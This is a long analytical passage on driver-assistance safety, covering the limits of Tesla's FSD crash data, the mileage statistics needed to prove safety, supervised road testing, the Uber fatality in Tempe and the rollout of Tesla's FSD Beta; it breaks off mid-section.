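The public records don't show whether Autopilot or FSD was on. Tesla withheld the narrative and the software version in all four cases. The speeds may have been measured before the crash rather than at impact.

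UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash* (2026) points out that the driver in Vineland may have taken over before the car left the road. Tesla told NHTSA that it had learned of the crash from the media. It reported having telematics data but did not tick the boxes for video or the event data recorder, according to ITHome's *特斯拉美国 Model Y 穿越高速隔离带致人死亡，驾驶辅助系统处于启用状态* (2026). A recording may still exist, since the police may have the wreck and its recorder.

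Tesla said it had all three kinds of data for the Naples crash of 30 September, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* (2026). Tesla may well be able to establish what the system was doing, but the public cannot.

The report on the Interstate 75 crash appeared among September's filings, more than three months after the crash. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three* (2026) does not explain the delay. The five-day deadline starts when a company learns of a crash, so the delay alone does not prove that Tesla broke the rule. The article also cites Electrek's count of 4,669 Tesla reports since 2019, 69 of them for fatal crashes. September's 264 reports were the most in any month, but without mileage data, we can't tell whether the software became more dangerous or people used it more.

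Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA* (2026) covers the El Dorado Hills and Interstate 75 crashes and stresses that a system being switched on does not prove it caused either one. On 18 November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) asked in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records.

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show why the missing narratives matter. In each, a Tesla had stopped on a busy motorway before another vehicle hit it. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* suggests that the car may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist, or may have stopped because the driver was asleep or ill. A false stop would be a software error, but the car should stop for an unresponsive driver, though perhaps not in a traffic lane. In both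 cases, the public reports give a speed of zero and a system that was on.

In June 2026, a Tesla in Texas drove into a house and killed a woman. Local authorities said its driver assistance had been on, but the NTSB's preliminary investigation found that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). The car crashed at over 70 mph. The driver says he had passed out. A 30-second window would include this crash if he overrode FSD within 30 seconds of the impact, but the pressed accelerator explains the speed much better than anything FSD did.

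### What Tesla's crash rates compare

Tesla's published figures look very favourable to FSD. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives recent figures for North America.

| Driving | Miles per major collision | FSD's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas using FSD | 5.1 to 5.7 million | |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | About 2.1 million | 2.4 to 2.7 times |
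| Tesla's estimate for all US vehicles | About 699,000 | 7 to 8 times |

The manually driven Teslas do three times as well as the estimate for all vehicles. FSD cannot have caused that difference, because it was off. On a multiplicative scale, more than half of the advertised sevenfold advantage therefore comes from the cars, their drivers, where they drive, or how Tesla counts crashes.

The way Tesla counts crashes favours FSD in the comparison with all vehicles. For the national average, Tesla divides the miles driven by all US vehicles by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. If one car is towed and the other drives away, both count, whereas a Tesla counts only if its own airbags or similar restraints deploy. Tesla says these federal data match its definition better than the other sources it considered, and that their limitations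 could bias the estimate either way. For example, crashes not reported to the police make the national average look safer than it is.

Two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, criticised these methods in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), draws on an investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy that Reuters published on 28 May. The senators write that Tesla could have used a separate category in federal data for crashes in which airbags deploy. They also object that Tesla compares its cars with much older ones, which have fewer safety features. Both criticisms are sound, but they mainly affect the sevenfold claim, because the comparison with manually driven Teslas uses the same crash definition and much more similar cars.

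The letter also criticises the five-second window and the gaps in telematics, which affect both comparisons by an unknown amount. If a missing signal hid the same share of crashes with FSD on and off, the ratio between the two rates would stay the same. FSD would look safer than it is if crashes with it on were more likely to go unreported, perhaps because they destroyed more antennas.

Former Tesla workers who labelled video for training the software told Reuters that they had seen cars hit a concrete wall and nearly hit children. Their accounts are good evidence that such errors occur, but not of how often, because the workers may have seen an unusually bad selection of drives.

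Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to collect mileage, road types and the data behind companies' safety claims. They asked why the agency lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes, but this exaggerates, since the order permits redaction of only three parts of a report. Their complaint is stronger for the software version. Owners can see it on their screens, so it is hard to understand why it should be secret after a fatal crash.

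Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, goes further and argues that Tesla's figures support no useful conclusions. That is too harsh on the comparison within Tesla's own fleet, which at least removes the worst mismatches. According to The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*, Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has studied Autopilot, said FSD seemed on the surface to be performing fairly well, but he had little faith in the numbers because of Tesla's "past deceptions".

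### Roads and drivers

A comparison within one fleet can still mislead if people use the system more on safer roads. Suppose cars crash once every 5 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether or not FSD is on. If 80% of FSD miles and 30% of manual miles are on motorways, FSD will have less than half as many crashes per mile overall.

| | Motorway share | Miles per crash, all roads |
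|---|---|---|
| FSD | 80% | 2.8 million |
| Manual driving | 30% | 1.3 million |

FSD appears 2.1 times as safe as driving without it, even though it makes no difference on either kind of road. This problem is probably worse for Autopilot, which people use mostly on motorways. In the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*.

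Tesla also publishes separate results for FSD by road type. In 2025, it reported reductions in major collisions of 44.7% on highways, 68.8% on arterial roads, 49.6% on urban roads and 40.3% on local streets, according to EVWire. The mix of motorways and other roads therefore cannot explain the whole difference. But on three of the four road types, the advantage is between 1.7 and 2.0 times, smaller than the headline figure of 2.4 or more. (For the national average, Tesla has no matching data by road type, so it assumes that crashes divide between highways and other roads as they do among its manually driven cars.)

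Drivers also choose when to use the system. If someone switches FSD off when it starts snowing, her most dangerous miles count as manual driving. If she takes over because FSD is driving badly and crashes six seconds later, that crash counts as manual too. Both cases make FSD look safer than it is, even when the comparison is limited to the same people driving the same cars on the same road.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for regulatory exemptions, claims that FSD has 99% fewer minor collisions than manual drivers during motorway lane changes. Part of that difference could arise because FSD and manual drivers make different lane changes. FSD can wait for an easy gap, while a driver close to her exit may have to accept a tight one.

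Insurance and police records avoid the problem of time windows, because researchers can count every crash, whether or not the automation was on. Researchers compare cars that have a partial automation system with similar cars that lack it. In 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published such studies of Nissan and BMW cars. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that features such as emergency braking already prevented.

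These studies could easily miss a real benefit. If drivers used a system for 10% of their miles and it halved their crashes during those miles, their total crashes would fall by only 5%. People who pay for the system may also drive differently from those who don't. But the results come from sources independent of the carmakers and do not support the idea that lane centring and adaptive cruise control make driving several times safer. The studies do not cover newer systems such as FSD.

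### How many miles it takes

Deaths are the outcome that matters most, and they are rare enough that a car can drive a very long way without one by luck. Suppose deaths occur independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving m miles without a death is e^(−r × m), where e is about 2.718. To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, we need enough miles that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of avoiding any death:

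e^(−r × m) = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives r × m = 3.0, so:

miles needed without a death = 3 / r

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in *Driving to Safety*, a report by the research organisation RAND, and got 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.74 / r, or 435 million miles.

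These distances would show only that the cars are no more deadly than average. Measuring their death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which at the average rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

The same formula helps us judge claims of a perfect record. Between April and June 2026, Teslas using FSD drove 16.6 million kilometres on Dutch motorways without a collision, according to Vasquez in *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report*. Dividing that distance by three, we can be 95% confident only that collisions happen less often than once every 5.5 million kilometres, or 3.4 million miles. Manually driven Teslas in North America have a major collision about every 2.1 million miles on all roads, and probably go further between them on motorways. The Dutch record is encouraging, but it does not show that FSD is safer there than a human driver.

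An early result can also change with more driving. In July, Tesla's figures for Europe showed FSD doing 5.2 times as well as manual driving over 65 million kilometres. EVWire reports that the ratio had fallen to 4.1 by 102 million kilometres.

### Why billions of miles do not settle it

Owners had driven 6.47 billion miles with FSD by the time The Verge Today quoted Goodall, far more than 275 million. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about 70 deaths would be expected over that distance, so a rate half as high should be easy to detect.

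This figure isn't comparable with the 69 fatal reports in Electrek's count, so the two don't show that FSD is about average. The reports include crashes on Autopilot, whose miles are not part of the 6.47 billion, and each report covers a crash, which can kill more than one person. The count also depends on the 30-second window and on Tesla learning of each crash.

Collecting data over more miles reduces random error but doesn't correct an unfair comparison. Tesla's 2025 figures for North America cover about 3 billion kilometres, or 1.9 billion miles. At one major collision every 5.1 million miles, that is roughly 365 collisions, with a margin of error from chance of about 10%. If drivers switch FSD off whenever the road becomes dangerous, the ratio is misleading and would remain so with a hundred times as many miles.

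The software also changes as the miles accumulate. Tesla's 6.47 billion miles, split evenly over 30 versions, would come to about 216 million miles each. Even with no deaths, that would be too few to show that a version was as safe as average. Combining the miles assumes that all the versions are equally safe, but an update can fix one error and introduce another, so a good record with older software doesn't guarantee that a new version is safe.

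Major collisions are common enough that a company could measure their rate for one software version before replacing it. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 collisions, or 490 million miles at Tesla's reported rate, which its North American drivers would cover in about three months. But a version with fewer major collisions could still kill more people if it was better at avoiding crashes in town and worse at detecting stopped lorries on motorways.

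Tesla could get much better evidence by giving FSD to a randomly chosen half of the owners who wanted it and counting every serious crash in both groups for several months, including crashes during manual driving. The two groups would have similar cars, drivers and roads, and the result would not depend on who was in control five or thirty seconds before impact. The experiment would need a large fleet, since many owners would use the system for only part of their driving, but Tesla already has more than three million cars in the United States.

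## Whether a supervising driver makes unfinished software safe enough to test

A trial on customers' cars could show how safe a version of the software is, but only after the company had put it in traffic. Developers who test unfinished software on public roads need a reason to think this acceptable beforehand. Their case usually has four premises:

1. Some dangerous situations are so rare or strange that developers will meet them only on real roads.
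2. A supervising driver corrects the software's errors, which keeps the risk to everyone nearby acceptable.
3. Data from these drives make the software better.
4. The sooner the software drives better than people do, the more lives it saves.

The premise about supervision matters most, because it is the only one that concerns the people on the road during the test.

### The case for starting early

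Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, two RAND researchers, made a well-known argument for early release in 2017. Their model compared 500 scenarios of how automated cars might arrive, spread and improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. It compared letting the public use the cars once they were 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Releasing them at 10% saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all conditions in the long term, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* puts the possible gain at hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

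Cars that drive slightly more safely than people prevent deaths as soon as they are in use, and early use also lets them improve sooner. Supporters of road testing can extend this reasoning to unfinished software, provided that supervision makes the tests safe. The essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* argues that the car's errors and the driver's should be reasonably independent. Drivers may also be more careful in complex situations, where the software is more likely to err. If the car and driver together crash no more often than an ordinary motorist, testing would bring the public safer cars sooner without adding risk.

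### How far the premises hold

Real roads produce situations that nobody would think to stage, but developers can study these without putting unfinished software in control. A person can drive while the sensors record and the software runs in the background, so that developers can compare its choices with the driver's. This method can't show how other road users would react to the software's driving, so the software eventually has to control a car in traffic, but developers can first fix the errors that recordings, simulations and test tracks reveal.

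Driving many miles is also an unreliable way to find rare dangers. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated cars, has estimated that brute-force road testing would take a billion miles (Koopman, 2018). Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) add that such testing will probably miss important unusual cases. The statistics behind such testing assume that failures are random and independent, but some happen only in particular conditions, such as snow, and testing can't reveal them if the cars never drive in those conditions.

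The data improve the software only if somebody notices an error, finds its cause and fixes it without creating another. Even then, the fix may work only in situations very similar to the one where the error occurred. Koopman and colleagues warn that software can pass its tests and still contain bugs those tests cannot find.

RAND makes a strong argument that delaying automated cars would lead to more deaths. Suppose automated cars would eventually save 12,000 lives a year. If an extra safeguard delayed the whole timetable by a month, about 1,000 more people would die in the long run. But RAND compared release dates for cars that were already safer than the average driver, and nobody knows whether software still in testing is that safe. A fatal crash can also cause a longer delay than a safeguard would. After the Tempe crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, then resumed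 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

### A model of supervised testing

How often a supervised car crashes because of its software depends on three quantities:

crashes per mile = e × m × c

Here e is the number of system errors per mile, m is the share of those errors that the driver misses or corrects too late, and c is the share of missed errors that cause a crash. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) also combine the software's failures with the supervisor's failures to correct them. They warn that supervision gets harder as the software matures.

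Suppose an early version of the software makes an error every 100 miles. The driver is busy and wary, and misses only one error in 10,000. The developers then reduce the error rate to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver now has so little to do that she misses one error in 100. All the numbers in the table are invented, and it assumes that half of all missed errors cause a crash.

| Stage | One error every | Errors missed | One missed error every | One crash every |
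|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million miles | 2 million miles |
| Improved | 10,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 1 million miles | 2 million miles |
| Improved again | 100,000 miles | 1 in 4 | 400,000 miles | 800,000 miles |
| Nearly finished | 10 million miles | 1 in 2 | 20 million miles | 40 million miles |

The first hundredfold reduction in software errors makes testing no safer, because it also makes the driver a hundred times more likely to miss each error. The next improvement makes testing more dangerous than it was at the start. Only the last version makes errors so rarely that the car is much safer even when the driver misses half of them.

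Better software therefore makes the test safer only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the share of errors the driver misses rises. Research on vigilance supports the idea that drivers miss a larger share as errors become rarer, but it doesn't support these particular numbers, and the share may rise much more slowly in practice. The essay on test drivers cites error rates from one every 13 miles, reportedly at Uber, to one every 80,000 miles, once reported by Google's project. A driver who supervises well at the first rate may not do so at the second.

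### What a company would have to measure

Counting interventions leaves out the errors that drivers miss, so if drivers intervene less often, the software may be making fewer errors or the drivers may be missing more of them.

To find missed errors, reviewers have to examine recordings of drives on which nothing seemed to go wrong. They can also stage errors on a closed course, although drivers who expect a test will be more alert than on a familiar city route. To estimate c, engineers can simulate what would have happened if nobody had intervened, but they need to do this separately for each kind of error.

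For example, suppose a system makes 1,000 errors. In 990 of them, the car drifts gently out of its lane. The driver misses 1% of these, and 1% of the missed drifts cause a crash. In the other ten, the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle. The driver misses 20% of those, and every miss causes a crash. The expected total is 2.1 crashes, nearly all involving stopped vehicles. An analyst who multiplied the 1,000 errors by their average miss rate and by their average chance of causing a crash if missed would predict only 0.24 crashes, about a ninth of that total. This estimate is too low because it ignores that the driver is more likely to miss the more dangerous errors.

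Showing that supervising drivers rarely miss software errors takes many miles of testing, as does showing that deaths are rare. To be 95% confident that drivers miss an error less than once in a million miles, a company needs about 3 million miles without a missed error.

The formula leaves out crashes in which the driver interferes with a correct decision by the software, and those in which another motorist hits the test car. Between September 2016 and March 2018, before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Rear-end crashes are common in city traffic, but some of these may have happened because the software braked when the driver behind did not expect it.

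### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system did. (Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.)

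| Time before impact | What the system recorded or did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Lidar detects an unknown object; the system treats it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The system classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
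| 1.5 s | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; it can no longer steer around her and holds back braking for a second |
| 0.2 s | It sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the wheel |

The system predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

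Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and their training prepared them for it. By then, the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber did not need more road testing to discover the situation, but it had not used what its staff knew to correct the software.

### Braking that Uber switched off

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. It then held back braking for one second. This gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the second began. If the danger remained, the car braked hard only when that would prevent the collision. If hard braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently.

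Hard braking could have helped even if it came too late to prevent the collision. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. By the braking formula, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. Real brakes take time to build up force, so the actual reduction would have been smaller.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations and assumed ideal sensors, but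 in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the conflicting commands so that the emergency braking could stay on during tests.

### The operator and the company

Phone records show that the operator's personal phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The phone was out of the camera's view, but the footage shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash.

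The operator had completed Uber's three-week training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue or impairment. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had not adequately recognised or controlled.

Uber's cars originally carried two people, one to supervise and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017, Uber combined the jobs after introducing a tablet that made recording easier. The company said this let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that the change came less than five months before the crash, and that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

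Uber also had a camera pointing at each operator, but its supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, so the 18 cases don't show how common phone use was. Uber should have tried to find out once it had these cases, because the safety of its tests depended on the operators.

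When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sounded an alert and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay in braking. In its own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation is good evidence that Uber had fixed the errors involved in this crash, but not that the software was free of errors Uber had yet to find.

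### Who took the blame

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

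Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can blame a human operator for the failure of a system that the operator had only limited control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator in Elish's comparison absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

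The idea fits Tempe only partly. The operator could have stopped the car, and she broke a rule she knew existed to protect people. Excusing her entirely would also give other test drivers less reason to pay attention. But she had no control over how the software treated pedestrians, the delay in braking, or the decision to leave her alone in the car. Punishing her gives other companies little reason to make safer decisions.

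Level 2 makes this problem more likely, because the driver is responsible even for hazards that the designers knew the software would miss. A court could fairly hold the driver responsible for watching a film and still ask whether the company had designed a job that people can do reliably.

### People who never agreed to the test

A test driver accepts the job and a customer chooses to switch the software on, but other road users make no such choice. Herzberg had no way of knowing that the approaching car was experimental. *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* argues that people should not have to be ready to jump out of a test car's way whenever they leave home.

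Learner drivers practice on public roads without the consent of everybody nearby, so road testing cannot require it either. The law instead sets conditions for learners on the public's behalf, and most people accept this partly because they or their children have also been learners. A company could likewise claim public permission for its tests if a legislature or regulator had set proper conditions for them. Arizona's 2015 executive order gave only weak permission because it did not require companies to apply before testing.

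The comparison with an instructor supervising a learner has limits. A learner's frequent mistakes keep the instructor alert, but good test software can drive a long way without making any. A software error can also exist in every car in a fleet, whereas a learner's bad habit affects only one. And a learner would normally expect a person walking across the road to keep walking. Uber's cars could not make that prediction, and other road users had no way of knowing this.

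Another reply is that all drivers impose risks on strangers, so a test car that adds no more risk than an ordinary one wrongs nobody. This is a good reply if the company can show that its cars meet that condition. *Three Safety Bins* points out that small test fleets drive so little that a reasonable programme should expect no deaths. Uber's 50,000 laps in Tempe came to about 560,000 miles, which would produce about 0.006 deaths at the average American rate that RAND used. One fatal crash is too few to establish a rate, and counting only the miles on the route where it happened exaggerates the contrast. But even ten times the distance would give only 0.06 expected deaths.

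Risk can also be unfairly distributed even when the average is acceptable. In *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2024) argues that companies should avoid concentrating risk on particular groups and avoid negligent driving, even if total harm falls. Software could reduce crashes between cars and still be more dangerous than a human driver to people who cross away from crosswalks. Those people could reasonably object that a benefit to motorists does not compensate them. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk* similarly considers law and a broader range of ethical issues in judging whether a car is safe enough.

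Defenders of testing reply that everybody gains if it leads to safer roads. RAND's figures make this a serious reason to test, but the benefit may never come, and if it does, the people who bear the risk today may not receive it. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that the promised benefits depend on making the cars safe and reliable at scale, and that companies have strong incentives to cut corners in ways that harm other road users.

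Even a large benefit justifies only the risks that a test needs. Uber could have learned how its software behaved around pedestrians with two people in each car. Using one operator per car let it run more cars with the same staff, which may have produced data faster, but slower testing with two would have exposed the public to less risk per mile of data.

### What a controlled test programme requires

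SAE International's J3018 is the main industry guidance on supervised road tests. SAE first published it as *Guidelines for Safe On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5* (2015) and revised it as *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). The revision drew on a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. AVSC (2019) recommends several safeguards that Uber lacked or had not properly enforced before the crash.

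| Safeguard | AVSC's recommendation | Uber before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | At least two in early-stage testing | One, from autumn 2017 |
| Breaks | 15 minutes every 2 hours | 20 to 40 minutes, required only after 4.5 hours of driving |
| Personal phones | Banned | Banned, but supervisors rarely checked |
| Watching the driver | Live alerts, or regular review of recordings | Infrequent review of recordings |
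| Drug tests | During selection, at random and on suspicion | A similar policy, which Uber enforced only sporadically |

AVSC published its advice 20 months after the crash, so Uber could not have followed it, but most of these measures were already familiar from other transport work.

Training should begin in a classroom and move to a closed course, then to supervised driving on public roads. AVSC recommends staging failures so that drivers can practise taking over, but never on public roads. It also wants companies to brief drivers at least daily on software changes and known limits, and to discuss each trip with them afterwards. AVSC gives no definitive shift limit for test drivers, but tells companies to base one on the rules for jobs such as flying or lorry driving.

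A second person helps most when her attention does not depend on the driver's. If the driver misses one error in 100 and the second person independently misses one in ten, together they miss only one in 1,000. But darkness can hide a hazard from both, and a second person who is typing notes may miss more than one in ten. Her presence might still discourage the driver from watching television.

Restricted routes limit the situations the software must handle, and lower speeds make crashes less severe. At 25 mph, a car has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph. But driving the same loop every night is boring, so companies may need to rotate drivers between routes.

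Managers should decide in advance which events will stop the tests. A company might stop after a driver misses any software error that could have killed someone, or when drivers look away more often than the company assumed in its safety calculations. Waiting for a crash is a poor rule because a small fleet can be much too dangerous and still go years without one. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave every employee a way to report a concern and request that testing stop. Managers then have to investigate the whole system. If they find a driver using a phone, they should check how many others do the same, as well as decide whether to dismiss her.

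All of this belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the test is acceptably safe. Koopman and Osyk say the safety case has to cover both the failures the company expects and how well people can supervise software that fails in those ways. The company therefore needs to estimate how often its drivers miss errors and revise the estimate when an update makes errors rarer.

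Koopman's blog post *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) calls the J3018 standard an excellent starting point but criticises it for paying little attention to whether drivers reduce the risk. The standard seems to be based on the assumption that trained drivers will be effective, and the case of the Tempe operator shows why a company has to check that they are. Koopman also wants the emergency stop button and other takeover controls to meet ISO 26262, a standard for electronic safety systems in cars, because an alert driver can do little if the car doesn't respond to her command.

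Following J3018 is voluntary. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety reports before testing, and that NHTSA evaluate those reports. Both recommendations were still open on 15 July 2026, according to BTW Media (2026).

### Customers as test drivers

J3018 and AVSC's guidance both exclude Level 2. A company that employs test drivers for a prototype Level 4 car therefore has detailed guidance on supervising them, but a company that gives unfinished Level 2 software to customers lacks such guidance, even though those customers also have to watch for errors that come without warning.

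Customers have some advantages over professional test drivers. They know their usual roads, can switch the system off when they feel uneasy, and often drive for less time than a professional on a long shift. A large group of them will also meet many more rare situations than a small test fleet. But the company has not selected them for attention or sobriety, and they may never have practised a takeover. They receive updates without a briefing, usually have no colleague to help them watch, and want to get somewhere rather than find faults.

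An error in the software can also cause more crashes when more customers use it. Suppose that test cars crash once every 2 million miles, as in the early stage of the model. Forty cars each driving 100 miles a day would have a crash about every 500 days. A million customers each using the software for 10 miles a day would have five crashes a day, even if they supervised as well as the professionals. The company would learn faster, but far more people would bear the risk before it could fix anything.

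A carmaker could reduce this gap by releasing an update to a few hundred customers first, on roads where its own staff have already tested it. It could require these customers to pass a practical takeover test. It could also monitor their attention and switch the feature off remotely if a stopping rule applied. It would still have to measure how many errors they missed, because results from professional drivers cannot show how well customers supervise.

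## How customer beta programmes have worked

In a customer beta, employees usually drive the new version first, then a chosen group of customers, then everyone who has paid for the feature. At each step, the company can decide who joins, what to tell them, what data to collect and what would make it stop. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta is the best-documented example because Tesla had to explain each recall of the software in writing.

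| Date | Cars | Which cars these were |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 824 | Driven by 753 employees and 71 other people |
| October 2021 | 11,728 | Had installed version 10.3 |
| January 2022 | 53,822 | Had any version of FSD Beta |
| February 2023 | 362,758 | Had FSD Beta or were about to receive it |
| October 2025 | 2,882,566 | Had been equipped with FSD, under its old name or its new one |

The March 2021 figures come from *Tesla discussions with DMV reveal interesting facts about FSD beta*, in which Farkas takes them from an email about a call between Tesla and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The other figures come from Tesla's recall filings and NHTSA. The figures measure slightly different things, so they are a better guide to the programme's scale than to its exact growth.

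### Who could join, and what they were told

Tesla released the first version to a limited early-access group on 20 October 2020, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). Five months later, more than 90% of the drivers were still employees, and Tesla planned to expand the group to only about 1,600 people. Employees are a good first group because the company can brief them, question them after a drive and order them to stop. But they probably know more than most customers about how the software fails, so their results don't reliably show how well customers will supervise it.

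In autumn 2021, Tesla began admitting customers to its FSD Beta in order of their Safety Score, highest first. The score is a rating out of 100 based on habits such as hard braking and following too closely. Drivers with a score of 98 had to wait for version 10.5 that November, according to *98 Safety Scorers to get Tesla FSD Beta 10.5 instead*, an article on the enthusiast site Not Tesla App.

The score probably kept out some reckless drivers. But it measured how well people drove, while beta users had to supervise a car that drove itself. A record of gentle braking doesn't show whether someone will notice that the car is about to run a red light. A high score didn't guarantee admission either. NHTSA once wrote to Tesla that the agency's own car had scored 99 over more than 700 miles and still had not received the beta, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla To Give NHTSA Access To FSD Beta After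 Old Request Surfaces*.

Before first using the beta, customers had to acknowledge that they must supervise it constantly, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). This step gave them no practice at supervising it.

Tesla gets information from the cars' data and from customers' complaints. Version 11.3 also let drivers send Tesla an anonymous voice message after an intervention to explain what had happened, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta v11.3 Improvements Explained in Plain English*. These messages are valuable because pedal data shows that a driver braked but not why, though drivers can't report errors they didn't notice.

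Tesla can also remove individual drivers. If a driver ignores several warnings to pay attention, the system switches off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a strikeout. According to release notes reproduced by Teslarati, Tesla suspends a driver's use of FSD after five strikeouts, so a driver can ignore repeated warnings on four trips and keep her access. Tesla sensibly does not count a driver's own takeovers against her, since that would discourage her from intervening.

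### Version 10.3

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 to its early-access drivers. By the next morning, customers were reporting that their cars braked or gave collision warnings for no reason. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* quotes drivers who called the update "terrifying" and "almost undrivable".

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) explains the fault. When a car woke from Sentry Mode, which watches for intruders while the car is parked, or from a similar standby mode, two of its computer chips could fail to communicate properly. The software that interpreted the video then ran less consistently and miscalculated the speeds of nearby vehicles, and the emergency braking system acted on those speeds.

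| Date | What Tesla did |
|---|---|
| Saturday 23 October, late | Released version 10.3 |
| Sunday 24 October | Cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it; on others, switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored older software, or both |
| Sunday evening | Reproduced the fault, found its cause and wrote a correction |
| Monday 25 October | Began sending out the correction and switched the safety functions back on |
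| Tuesday 26 October | Decided to file a recall |
| By 12 November | Had the correction installed on every affected car |

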